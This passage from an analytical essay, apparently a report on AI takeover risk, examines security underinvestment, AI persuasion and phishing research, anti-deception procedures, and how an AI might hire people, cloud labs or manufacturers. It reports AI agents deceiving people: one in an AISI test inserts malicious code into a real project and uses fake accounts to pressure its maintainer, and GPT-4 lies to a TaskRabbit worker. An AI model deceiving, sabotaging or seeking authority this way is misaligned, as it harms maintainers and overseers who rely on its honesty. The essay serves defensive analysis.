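Adoption just above half would not be enough against an attacker who can search for the unprotected systems. For hardening to outpace a misaligned AI, at least one important defence that separate owners must install needs to go from 10% to 90% adoption in about three years. If that happens by 2030 without a legal deadline or a single vendor's default driving it, the record of the past thirty years will have become a poor guide to how fast defences spread. If only defences controlled by a few vendors still spread that fast, forecasters should keep using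 the record for all others.

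## Why firms and states buy too little security

Even if AI makes hardening cheap, someone still has to choose to pay for it, and much of the benefit goes to other people, an effect economists call an externality. Optimists expect cheap tools and frightening attacks to get firms and governments to spend anyway, while pessimists expect each firm to stop spending once its own likely losses look small.

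### Who suffers when security fails

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. In one of his examples, cash-machine fraud, American banks had to prove the customer wrong when a withdrawal was disputed, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud and spent less on security.

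Anderson also repeated the economist Hal Varian's point that people might pay $100 for software that protects their own computer, but hardly anyone would pay $1 to stop it from being used to attack Amazon. The owner of a forgotten PHP server has similarly little reason to secure it if intruders use it only to reach somebody else.

Buyers also struggle to tell secure products from insecure ones. Anderson illustrated this with the economist George Akerlof's example of a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so only bad cars remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security can't easily charge more for it. Official certificates helped less than people hoped, because the vendor paid for the evaluation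 and could choose a lenient evaluator.

AI could help buyers judge the hidden quality of a product's security. A buyer could have a model attack a test copy before signing the contract, which used to require expensive specialists. But this would show buyers only how well the product protects them, and they would still have little reason to pay for protecting others.

### Protection that depends on the neighbours

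A firm's own protection is also worth less when its neighbours are insecure. Kunreuther and Heal (2003), in *Interdependent Security*, showed that identical firms can end up in one of two stable situations, where either all of them invest or none do.

In Kunreuther and Heal's example, two firms each face a 20% chance of losing $1,000 through their own systems, and a 10% chance of catching the problem from the other firm if that firm is unprotected. Protection costs $185. If the other firm is protected, buying protection saves $200 on average, which is more than it costs. If the other firm is unprotected, buying protection saves only $180, which is less than it costs, because one time in ten the firm would have suffered the loss anyway. So both may go without and lose $280 each on average, although both would be better off paying $185.

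Larger networks weaken the incentive to buy security. If one infected computer can infect all the others, then with the same figures, protection is worth about $77 to a firm with nine unprotected neighbours and about $1 to a firm with 49. The model assumes that a second breach does no further damage. This assumption fits ordinary break-ins poorly but fits a takeover fairly well, because a takeover can happen only once.

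### How much a firm should spend

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculated how much a firm should spend on security if it cares only about its own expected losses. If an attack is certain and would succeed with probability v when the firm spends nothing extra, then spending z dollars lowers that probability to v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much security a dollar buys. With α = 0.00001, the first $100,000 halves the chance of a breach, and the next $100,000 cuts it to a third of the original.

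The firm should keep spending until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected loss. If L is the loss from a breach, the best amount is:

z = (√(vαL) − 1) / α

If a firm has a 50% chance of a breach that would cost it $10 million (v = 0.5, L = $10 million), vαL is 50, and its square root is about 7.07. Subtracting 1 and dividing by α gives optimal security spending of about $607,000, or 12% of the $5 million the firm would expect to lose if it did nothing. If the breach also harms customers and suppliers, so that the total loss is $100 million, the best spending for everyone combined is about $2.14 million. The extra $1.53 million would reduce total expected losses by about $4.8 million, but only a tenth of that saving, about $480,000, would go to the firm.

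The same formula shows what cheaper security would do. If AI made each dollar ten times as effective, α would be 0.0001.

| Loss counted | Security per dollar | Best spending | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own, $10 million | Today's | $607,000 | 7.1% |
| Everyone's, $100 million | Today's | $2.14 million | 2.2% |
| Firm's own, $10 million | Ten times as much | $214,000 | 2.2% |
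| Everyone's, $100 million | Ten times as much | $697,000 | 0.7% |

The firm becomes much safer and cuts its budget by nearly two-thirds. Its chance of a breach is still about 3.2 times what would be best for everyone, the same ratio as before. Cheap AI can therefore bring a lot of hardening without closing the gap between private and public interests. This assumes that attackers don't improve at the same time.

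Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad classes of formula linking security spending to breaches, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. But in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson found other formulas that meet their conditions and for which the best amount is close to 50%, or almost 100% if one technical condition is relaxed.

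In one of the two classes, a modest budget barely improves a system that is extremely vulnerable, as an old one may be, so the firm's best choice may be to spend nothing. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with a possible loss of $400,000, the firm invests only if the chance of a successful attack is between about 10% and 70%. The firm leaves systems above that range unprotected, and a misaligned AI could look for them.

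### A loss that nobody carries

Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses and the protection of public assets from their model. The risk of an AI takeover involves both to an extreme degree. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so a breach that ends human control would cost it no more than one that bankrupts it. Its owners would suffer from a takeover along with everyone else, but one firm's spending would hardly change the odds.

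Suppose a breach at the firm in the example raised the chance of a takeover by one in a million. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, so losing one year of it would add over $100 million to the expected harm, ten times the firm's own loss. A permanent loss of control would be far worse, but the firm has no reason to count any of this harm.

Insurers can't fill this gap. They use premiums from many clients to pay the few who suffer a loss, but an AI takeover would hit all clients at once and might leave no insurer or court to settle the claims. Insurers already avoid covering much smaller disasters. Since 2023 the Lloyd's insurance market in London has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

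Underinvestment in security would be easier to fix if a misaligned AI had to get past a few organisations, such as the AI developers and the largest cloud companies. A government could pay or compel a dozen firms to improve their security much more easily than a million.

Governments bear national losses, but they have their own reasons to leave security flaws unfixed. Anderson imagined an American intelligence agency that finds a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, while keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million Europeans and Japanese. The agency gets credit for successful spying but rarely learns of attacks on Americans that exploit the same flaw.

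The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities could lead rational firms to underinvest in cybersecurity. Yet the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

### Maintainers who get the reports but not the money

Open-source software is the clearest case of this kind of underspending, because everyone can use it without paying. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed exposed secrets on a large share of the web's encrypted servers. The flaw was in OpenSSL, a project that had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations. Within weeks, technology companies pledged $3.9 million to important open-source projects. Ten years later, 60% of maintainers surveyed by Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers, still described themselves as unpaid. PHP, whose foundation had one full-time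 employee, was better staffed than many projects.

AI-written bug reports have added another externality, because a sender can produce one with almost no effort but the maintainer has to check it. In 2025, only about one in twenty reports sent to curl described a real vulnerability. If checking each report took two hours, finding one real flaw would take a working week. Daniel Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards in January 2026 because they attracted so many worthless reports.

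The Glasswing disclosures showed that better models produce better vulnerability reports, but Pesoli and colleagues point out that maintainers' funding doesn't automatically grow with the number of reports. Most of the visible money goes to discovery. Google, for example, paid outside researchers more than $17 million for reports in 2025, over 40% more than the year before. OpenAI paid for the audit that found PHP's flaw, but the audit didn't give PHP more people to fix it.

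The sums needed are small by the industry's standards. Employing two engineers at $200,000 a year on each of 5,000 widely used projects would cost $2 billion a year. That is less than 1% of the $240 billion that Gartner forecast in 2025 for worldwide information security spending in 2026. But any one company could leave the others to pay.

### Laws, liability and insurance

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes manufacturers pay for some of this. It covers most products with digital parts sold in the EU, including software, and has been in force since December 2024. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had 24 hours to report a flaw once they learn that attackers are using it. From 11 December 2027 their products must also have no known exploitable flaws when sold, and they must provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5%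 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Volunteers who don't sell their software are exempt, but a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component has to tell its maintainers and share any fix it has written. Projects like curl could then receive fixes along with bug reports. The Act leaves two large gaps in hardening. Most of its duties don't apply to a product sold before December 2027 unless the maker substantially changes it, and the Act doesn't require owners to install updates, which was the slowest part in the PHP case.

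The fine needed to make a firm protect itself grows with the number of unprotected firms it is connected to. In Kunreuther and Heal's two-firm example, a fine of just over $5 would make protection worthwhile even if the other firm had none. With 49 unprotected neighbours, the fine would have to be about $184, nearly the full cost of protection.

Liability would also make firms count the harm they do to others, and in the two-firm example each would then be willing to pay up to $300 for protection. But someone has to prove where the damage came from. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months to trace the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 to a particular bag. An AI that moved through twenty companies' servers and deleted the logs might be harder to trace. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product-liability rules that cover software, but these compensate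 individuals, not businesses. A bankrupt company also can't pay for a catastrophe.

Insurers can require protection as a condition of cover, but each insurer cares mainly about its own clients. In the two-firm example, an insurer covering only one firm would offer it a $180 discount for protecting itself if its neighbour were unprotected, which is less than the $185 cost of protection. A single insurer covering both firms could require both to protect themselves and give each a $200 discount. Real cyber insurers compete, so they can't easily do this across a whole economy.

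### Gold Eagle and voluntary money

The American government has mostly chosen coordination. Gold Eagle, which the White House (2026) launched in July under an executive order, collects reports of flaws from government and industry, uses AI to sort them and passes priorities to defenders. It relies on "existing authorities and resources", which suggests it has little new money. It doesn't order companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

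Gold Eagle could still save much wasted work. According to ExecutiveGov, it checks and deduplicates reports before they enter CISA's existing disclosure system. CISA's Jay Gazlay said in October that the agency was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, MeriTalk reported. He also said most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored", so a reliable list of the urgent ones would be valuable to a small IT department. Experts interviewed in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government had oversold the programme but agreed that it could help with priorities. A list based on what criminals attack might leave out the flaws that a misaligned AI would prefer.

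AI developers have paid for some hardening. In March 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to the Linux Foundation's security work. Anthropic also offered $35 million in credits, but maintainers can't use credits for living expenses. Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency paid for PHP's 2024 audit. These programmes help, but their funders can end any of them when budgets tighten.

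### Whether visible attacks will raise spending

Optimists can argue that AI is making attacks too common to ignore. On 30 November 2026, CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents, without giving a total, in which attackers used AI agents against federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. The agents used familiar methods and flaws but worked faster and reached more targets. This gives owners who thought they were too small to attack a self-interested reason to spend on security. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a firm that came to expect a $20 million loss instead of $10 million would raise its spending from $607,000 to $900,000.

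Cheaper protection also makes cooperation easier. In a network of 50 firms with the figures from Kunreuther and Heal's example, buying protection at $185 pays only if all 49 other firms already have it. At $50, it pays if at least 36 of them do. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* adds that once everyone has protection, nobody has a reason to remove it. So a temporary subsidy or a rule for the largest firms might be enough to get the rest to buy protection.

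I think this is the best economic argument for the optimists, but the evidence for it is still thin. Gartner's forecast implied that security spending would grow 12.5% in 2026. At that rate, spending would take almost eleven years to grow 3.5-fold, the increase that the tenfold loss called for in the Gordon–Loeb example. Firms also seem to be getting slower at repairs. According to GitLab's *What CISA's new cyber strategy means for how you ship software*, Verizon's 2026 report found that firms had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that the median time to a full fix had risen from 32 days to 43. Verizon's figures probably describe mostly 2025, before the strongest models were available to defenders.

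Firms also learn from visible attacks to defend against visible attackers. When a criminal encrypts a company's files, the company loses money and has a reason to improve its security. A misaligned AI that copies passwords and waits causes no such immediate loss to prompt improvements, so firms could spend much more on security and still choose the wrong defenses.

### Signs that somebody is paying

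From December 2027, researchers could use the Cyber Resilience Act to compare how quickly makers fix flaws in products covered by its new duties and in the same makers' older models that are still in use. If the covered products get fixes much sooner, that would show that legal pressure can produce hardening that the market did not. If owners install those fixes no faster, the law will also have to apply to owners.

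Verizon's figures would test whether cheap AI is enough to get firms to fix their security flaws without new laws. Its 2026 report found that, across all the firms it covered, 26% of the flaws known to be under attack were fully fixed. If American firms fully fixed more than half by 2028, that would be good evidence that lower costs can overcome weak incentives. If the share stayed near a quarter while security budgets grew, the extra money would be going to something other than repairs.

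Funding for open-source maintainers would be a harder test, because the companies that pay get little of the benefit. Pledges made just after a crisis such as Heartbleed are weak evidence. If companies were still paying thousands of maintainers after two years without a major open-source flaw in the news, they would have started to pay for other people's security as well as their own.

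## Persuading and deceiving people

A firm with flawless software is still exposed if an attacker can persuade its staff to grant access. Nobody can patch people the way programmers patch code, but optimists reply that AI advisers can help people, or that rules can make one person's mistake harmless. The main question is whether these measures protect human judgement as well as patches protect software.

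An attacker might try to change opinions so that voters or officials favour a policy. It might try to deceive someone into a harmful act, such as approving a payment, where one mistake is enough. Or it might try to build lasting trust, so that people keep following its advice and give it more authority, as officials do with Agent-5 in AI 2027. Most experiments measure opinions, but a takeover would probably depend more on deceiving people into harmful acts and gaining their trust.

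### Changing opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table gives the average change in agreement compared with people who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

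| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. None of the human persuaders scored above the AI's average.

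The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

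Earlier research suggests that cheaper models can also be persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Training a small open model to pick its most persuasive replies raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

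Chatbots also shifted opinions about candidates in experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved Harris voters 1.5 points, according to the health news site The Doctor Will See You Now. The shifts were about ten points in Canada and Poland. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, Nature Asia (2025) noted, so the effect could differ in a real campaign.

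### What the opinion experiments leave open

Most of the persuasive effect fades. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants, a median of ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. In the 2025 study, 36–42% of one model's effect remained after a month.

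A small or temporary shift in opinion can still matter at the right moment. If ten committee members each have an even chance of backing an AI's proposal, it gets at least six votes 38% of the time. If persuasion raises each member's chance to 60%, that figure rises to 63%, and the persuasion only has to last until the vote.

Participants in the experiments also had to give up very little. Someone who donates a £1 bonus loses nothing they had before the study, whereas an engineer who hands over control of a power station risks prison. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could persuade her to do it. The AI did change the minds of some people with firm views. Among those who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. But people risk far less by changing their minds about a policy than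 by betraying an employer.

In other ways the experiments may understate the danger. The persuaders were strangers who exchanged text with people for a few minutes, whereas a misaligned AI inside a company could talk to the same manager every day for a year. The newest models also came out after the last conversations in May 2026.

### One harmful act

The clearest real case of an AI trying to deceive someone into a harmful act comes from a cyber test AISI ran in July 2026. Agents asked to solve a security puzzle on a simulated network took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. One agent wrongly believed that a real open-source project offered a way to solve the puzzle. Without being told to deceive anyone, it proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it.

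A Texas student noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent altered the code and argued with him, and then a second fake account defended the change, claiming to have reviewed it. The student began to doubt himself, but he ran the code in an isolated environment, examined it with Claude's help, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

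The maintainer's refusal shows that people can resist a persistent AI, but one incident isn't enough to tell how often they would. AISI was also unsure how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

There are better numbers for phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to click a link or reveal a password. In a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 54% of volunteers clicked links in emails that an AI had researched and written by itself. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12% for generic messages.

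Training people to spot phishing does little to help. Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months and randomly chose who received training. Trained staff fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often. The content of the email mattered far more. About 2% of staff clicked on a fake password notice, and 31% clicked on a fake change to holiday policy. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun studied over 14,000 employees at another organisation for 15 months and reported in 2022 that the usual lesson shown after a click may even have made people more likely to click again. However, staff reported suspicious emails quickly enough for the organisation to use the reports as a warning system.

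Even good training would not protect a large organisation from an attacker who needs only one success. If each of 500 employees has a 2% chance of falling for a message, the chance that at least one does is 99.996%. If training halved each person's chance, it would still be 99.3%. An AI filter that stopped 97% of the messages would cut it to about 26%, even without training. Heiding's team found that the best model they tried recognised 97% of their phishing emails without flagging any legitimate ones, though the set was small.

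Defenders using filters lack the head start that developers have in finding bugs, because an attacker can run a message through a copy of a public filter and rewrite it until it passes. Filters also raise false alarms. If one message in 1,000 is a scam, and a filter catches 97% of scams but wrongly flags 1% of honest messages, only about 9% of its warnings are correct, and people will probably stop reading them.

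### Whether people would follow an adviser

Buterin proposes giving each person a loyal AI adviser only slightly weaker than the persuader. The best evidence that such an adviser could change minds comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence against it. Belief fell by about 20%, and the reduction lasted at least two months. In September 2026 the researchers released corrected data covering 2,044 believers, and the result held.

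A replication by Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found a smaller effect. Confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by 12%, and in other unfounded beliefs by 6%. The results did not differ significantly between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to an expert. That suggests the evidence changed people's minds, and that an AI adviser would not need to seem human to persuade people.

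AI can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, then had a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. In a second conversation, an AI told the people who had heard false claims that the first AI had misled them, and rebutted those claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level.

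This is the closest thing to a test of Buterin's proposal, and the result is encouraging, because an honest AI of about the same strength undid everything the dishonest one had achieved. But the conditions favoured the adviser. It had the information that the first conversation was deceptive, it spoke last, and its listener was already taking part in the study. Outside a study, an adviser would have to detect the deception itself, and the persuader could return the next day.

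An honest adviser may lose little persuasive power when the facts are on its side. When an ordinary GPT-4o was told to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two-thirds, while its power to debunk them stayed roughly the same. Such an instruction helps against lies, but does little against selective truths or on policy questions that facts can't settle.

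An adviser that is slightly weaker may not be at a large disadvantage either. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training computation makes a model only about 1.6 points more persuasive, less than the 3.5-point difference between two versions of GPT-4o with different post-training. If this pattern continued, an adviser one generation behind would lose some arguments but not all. Nobody knows whether it holds for systems far more capable than those in the study.

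Trust is harder to secure. Participants in the conspiracy experiments rated the misleading AI as more collaborative and informative than the debunking one, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. People seem to like an adviser that supports what they already half believe. Distrust is also easy to create. In an experiment described in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to move people towards the consensus view of economists when they perceived it as politically biased. A persuader could therefore attack an adviser's reputation instead of rebutting its arguments. This would be easier if people already doubted the adviser, and Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* that chatbots worked despite people seeing them as AI.

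The adviser also helps only if people use it. The experiments recruited participants and gave them the AI, yet more than 40% of those who started Boissin's study dropped out. Debunking AIs of the kind Yudkowsky asked about exist in laboratories, but a person in the middle of a delusion has little reason to open one. An adviser switched on by default would reach far more people, as Google's login protection did, but it would carry the same risk as other centrally controlled defaults.

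An adviser is probably most useful when its user can check the answer. The Texas student could run the code and see what it did, so he did not have to decide whether Claude was more trustworthy than two strangers. Someone deciding whether to let an AI run a ministry has no equivalent test.

### Rules that work when people are fooled

Institutions already guard against staff being deceived. Under a call-back rule, a clerk who receives a request to change a supplier's bank details has to ring the supplier on a number already on file. Even if a fraudster convinces the clerk, the clerk still makes the call, and the real supplier denies sending the request. The rule relies on confirmation from a known person through a separate channel rather than on the clerk's judgment of the message.

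Arup, an engineering firm, lost about $25 million in Hong Kong in early 2024 because its checks lacked that separation. A finance worker was suspicious of a message about a secret transaction until he joined a video call with what looked like several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, and he made 15 transfers. Later that year, a Ferrari executive received a call from someone convincingly imitating the chief executive's voice. The Ferrari executive asked which book the chief executive had recently recommended to him, and the caller hung up.

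Rules that need two people's approval depend on the same separation. If a deception fools each approver 10% of the time and their errors are independent, it gets past both 1% of the time. If both rely on the same forged document, the figure could be close to 10%. The second fake account in the AISI incident was meant to look like an independent reviewer, so the institution has to choose the second approver itself. An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt also has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, unless a failed attempt triggers an alarm.

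Rules could make AI less persuasive. AI lost its lead over debaters when the researchers limited the length and speed of its responses, so a committee could accept only short written submissions and wait a day before voting. Members could still be swayed, since the AI moved opinions by nearly ten points even under those limits, but they would have time to check a dozen claims instead of hearing 37.

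All such rules have exceptions, and somebody has the power to change them. A chief executive can order a clerk to skip the call, and an urgent crisis is a good excuse for doing so. There is no evidence on how often staff follow the rules under pressure from a skilled AI, and the Arup and Ferrari cases cannot show this.

### Lasting trust

An adviser with people's lasting trust can get around procedures because those people may be the ones who write the procedures. In the AI 2027 scenario, officials choose to give Agent-5 more control, so calling them back to verify the decision would only confirm it.

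A persuader that speaks to someone regularly may not need durable effects, though no experiment has measured this directly. Suppose each monthly conversation moves a person's opinion 10 points, 40% of any change survives until the next month, and the effects add up. Eventually, the opinion would be about 17 points from its starting point just after each conversation and about 7 points from it just before the next. But people might just as well grow tired of the persuader, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the questions for future research.

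Institutions can limit how much authority people hand to an AI they trust. They could require that people keep some decisions, that two AI advisers from different developers see the same information, or that any transfer of authority to an AI expires after a year unless a body outside the AI's influence renews it. These limits are stronger in a constitution or a treaty than in an office manual. They would work best if adopted before anyone relies on the AI.

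### A persuader against an adviser

Researchers could test AI persuasion directly on people who have something to lose. They could recruit open-source maintainers, payment clerks and office managers, give each an account holding a few hundred pounds that they could keep, and have them handle requests for six weeks. Most requests would be honest. The rest would come from a strong AI persuader that could lie, pose as colleagues and try to discredit any adviser. The researchers would need the participants' consent in advance and would have to keep every message inside a closed system.

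The experiment would split participants into five groups. One would work alone, one would have an adviser as strong as the persuader, one would have an adviser six months behind the persuader, one would follow a call-back rule without an adviser, and one would have both the weaker adviser and the rule. Detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of people who make a harmful mistake would take about 200 people per group, far fewer than the conversation studies used. The researchers would also count the honest requests that people refused, because someone could avoid harmful mistakes by refusing everything, and record how many people were still consulting the adviser in the last week.

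If the weaker adviser cut harmful mistakes by 90% without many more wrongful refusals, Buterin's proposal would have strong support. If people stopped using the adviser, or the persuader turned them against it, defenders would have to rely on procedures. If the rule worked just as well without an adviser, institutions could protect themselves long before every member had a trustworthy AI. A longer experiment could let participants vote each month on whether to relax the rule while the persuader also served as a helpful assistant, to test whether good service alone is enough to get people to remove their own protection.

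## Hiring people, laboratories and factories

An AI that cannot persuade people to help it may still be able to pay them, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that orders from commercial suppliers. How realistic this is depends on whether people who sell physical work can tell what the work is for, and whether governments can make them check.

### How an order becomes physical work

The simplest thing to buy is a person's time. On a task platform such as TaskRabbit, a customer posts a job with a price and a location, a worker accepts it and reports that it is done, and the platform releases the money. Platforms have good reason to check workers, who may enter a customer's home. They usually check customers' payment and identity too, but have less reason to ask why a customer wants a parcel moved.

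A cloud laboratory runs experiments for paying customers, who don't need to visit. The customer opens an account, sends or orders samples, and writes the procedure as computer instructions. The laboratory's software checks that its machines can carry out the procedure, staff load the materials, robots run the steps, and the customer downloads the data. This leaves a digital record that is often more complete than a scientist's notebook, but a list of volumes and temperatures doesn't necessarily show the purpose of an experiment.

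A contract manufacturer makes products to another company's design. The customer sends drawings and a specification, and the manufacturer quotes a price and makes a sample. Once the customer approves the sample, the manufacturer produces and ships the batch. Its engineers study the design closely, mainly to see whether they can make it at a profit. If the goods are going abroad, other staff may check the product and the buyer against government lists.

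### What AI systems have bought so far

In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, the evaluation team that later became METR tested whether the model could get help from a person. GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker and got them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said no and made up an excuse. The researchers helped it use the website, so the test showed that the model could produce a useful lie, not that it could organise a project.

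Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people openly on RentAHuman, a marketplace where they post paid tasks (Becher 2026, *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*). By the middle of that month, more than 518,000 people had signed up, according to a WIRED count relayed in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. Sign-ups far exceeded the work being done. Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that 30 people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel, but the job remained incomplete. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. The company's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, now lists live deployments, including an AI-managed laundromat.

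Humans have paid others to do far more harmful work. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. Russia's Wagner Group had recruited their organiser, Dylan Earl, online, and a British court jailed him for 17 years. Workers may not know what they are taking part in. The two women who attacked Kim Jong Nam, half-brother of North Korea's leader, at a Malaysian airport in 2017 said they thought they were filming a prank show. These cases are strong evidence that some people will do dangerous work for a stranger. But police caught the people who carried out both attacks, and an AI whose developers could still switch it off would have to worry that an investigation would lead back to it.

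AI systems have also directed skilled laboratory work. In 2025 Huimin Zhao's group at the University of Illinois reported a system in which AI models chose enzyme variants and a robotic laboratory made and tested them. It greatly improved two enzymes in four weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory to find a cheaper way to make a standard protein. The model designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost by 40%. Staff still prepared and loaded the materials. Ginkgo was a partner in the project, so the result does not show whether a laboratory would accept an AI as an unknown customer.

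### Advice without skilled hands

An AI might avoid professional suppliers by hiring amateurs and telling them what to do. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested something close to this in the summer of 2025. They gave 153 novices laboratory tasks modelled on work with viruses, and randomly assigned about half of them to have access to AI models and the rest to have only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

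With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a benefit. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the completion rate, a trial of this size would have had about a 70% chance of missing it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Newer models might also do better.

So the trial is fair evidence that advice from mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent technicians. It is much weaker evidence about what an AI with money could do, because the AI could hire a trained technician or send the work to a professional laboratory.

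### Equipment altered before it arrives

An attacker can also tamper with a product that someone else has ordered, so that the buyer installs the weakness inside their own defences. States have done this several times. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, and sold weakened machines to governments around the world. Documents published in 2014 described the US National Security Agency intercepting network equipment in transit, adding surveillance tools and sending it on. Israel hid explosives in pagers and radios that Hezbollah bought as ordinary equipment. The devices blew up across Lebanon in September 2024, killing dozens of people and wounding about 3,000.

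These operations took trained staff, money and, for Crypto AG, decades of secrecy. An AI would have to buy or talk its way into a similar position, unless a manufacturer had already put it in charge of designing circuits or inspecting products.

Buyers can open and inspect some of the devices they receive. If someone has altered 100 devices in a batch of 10,000, a buyer who opens 100 at random has about a 63% chance of finding at least one altered device. If someone has altered only the device meant for a particular control room, the chance is 1%. Buying from several makers probably helps more against that sort of tampering, because one bad component then cannot disable everything.

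### Who has to check a DNA order

The most developed system of checks covers synthetic DNA, which companies make to order for medical and biological research. Engineering a virus that could cause a pandemic almost always requires synthetic DNA, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) from the Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the Great Refactor. A seller can check who the customer is and compare the order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous organisms and toxins. An order for DNA reveals more about the buyer's purpose than an order for most other laboratory supplies.

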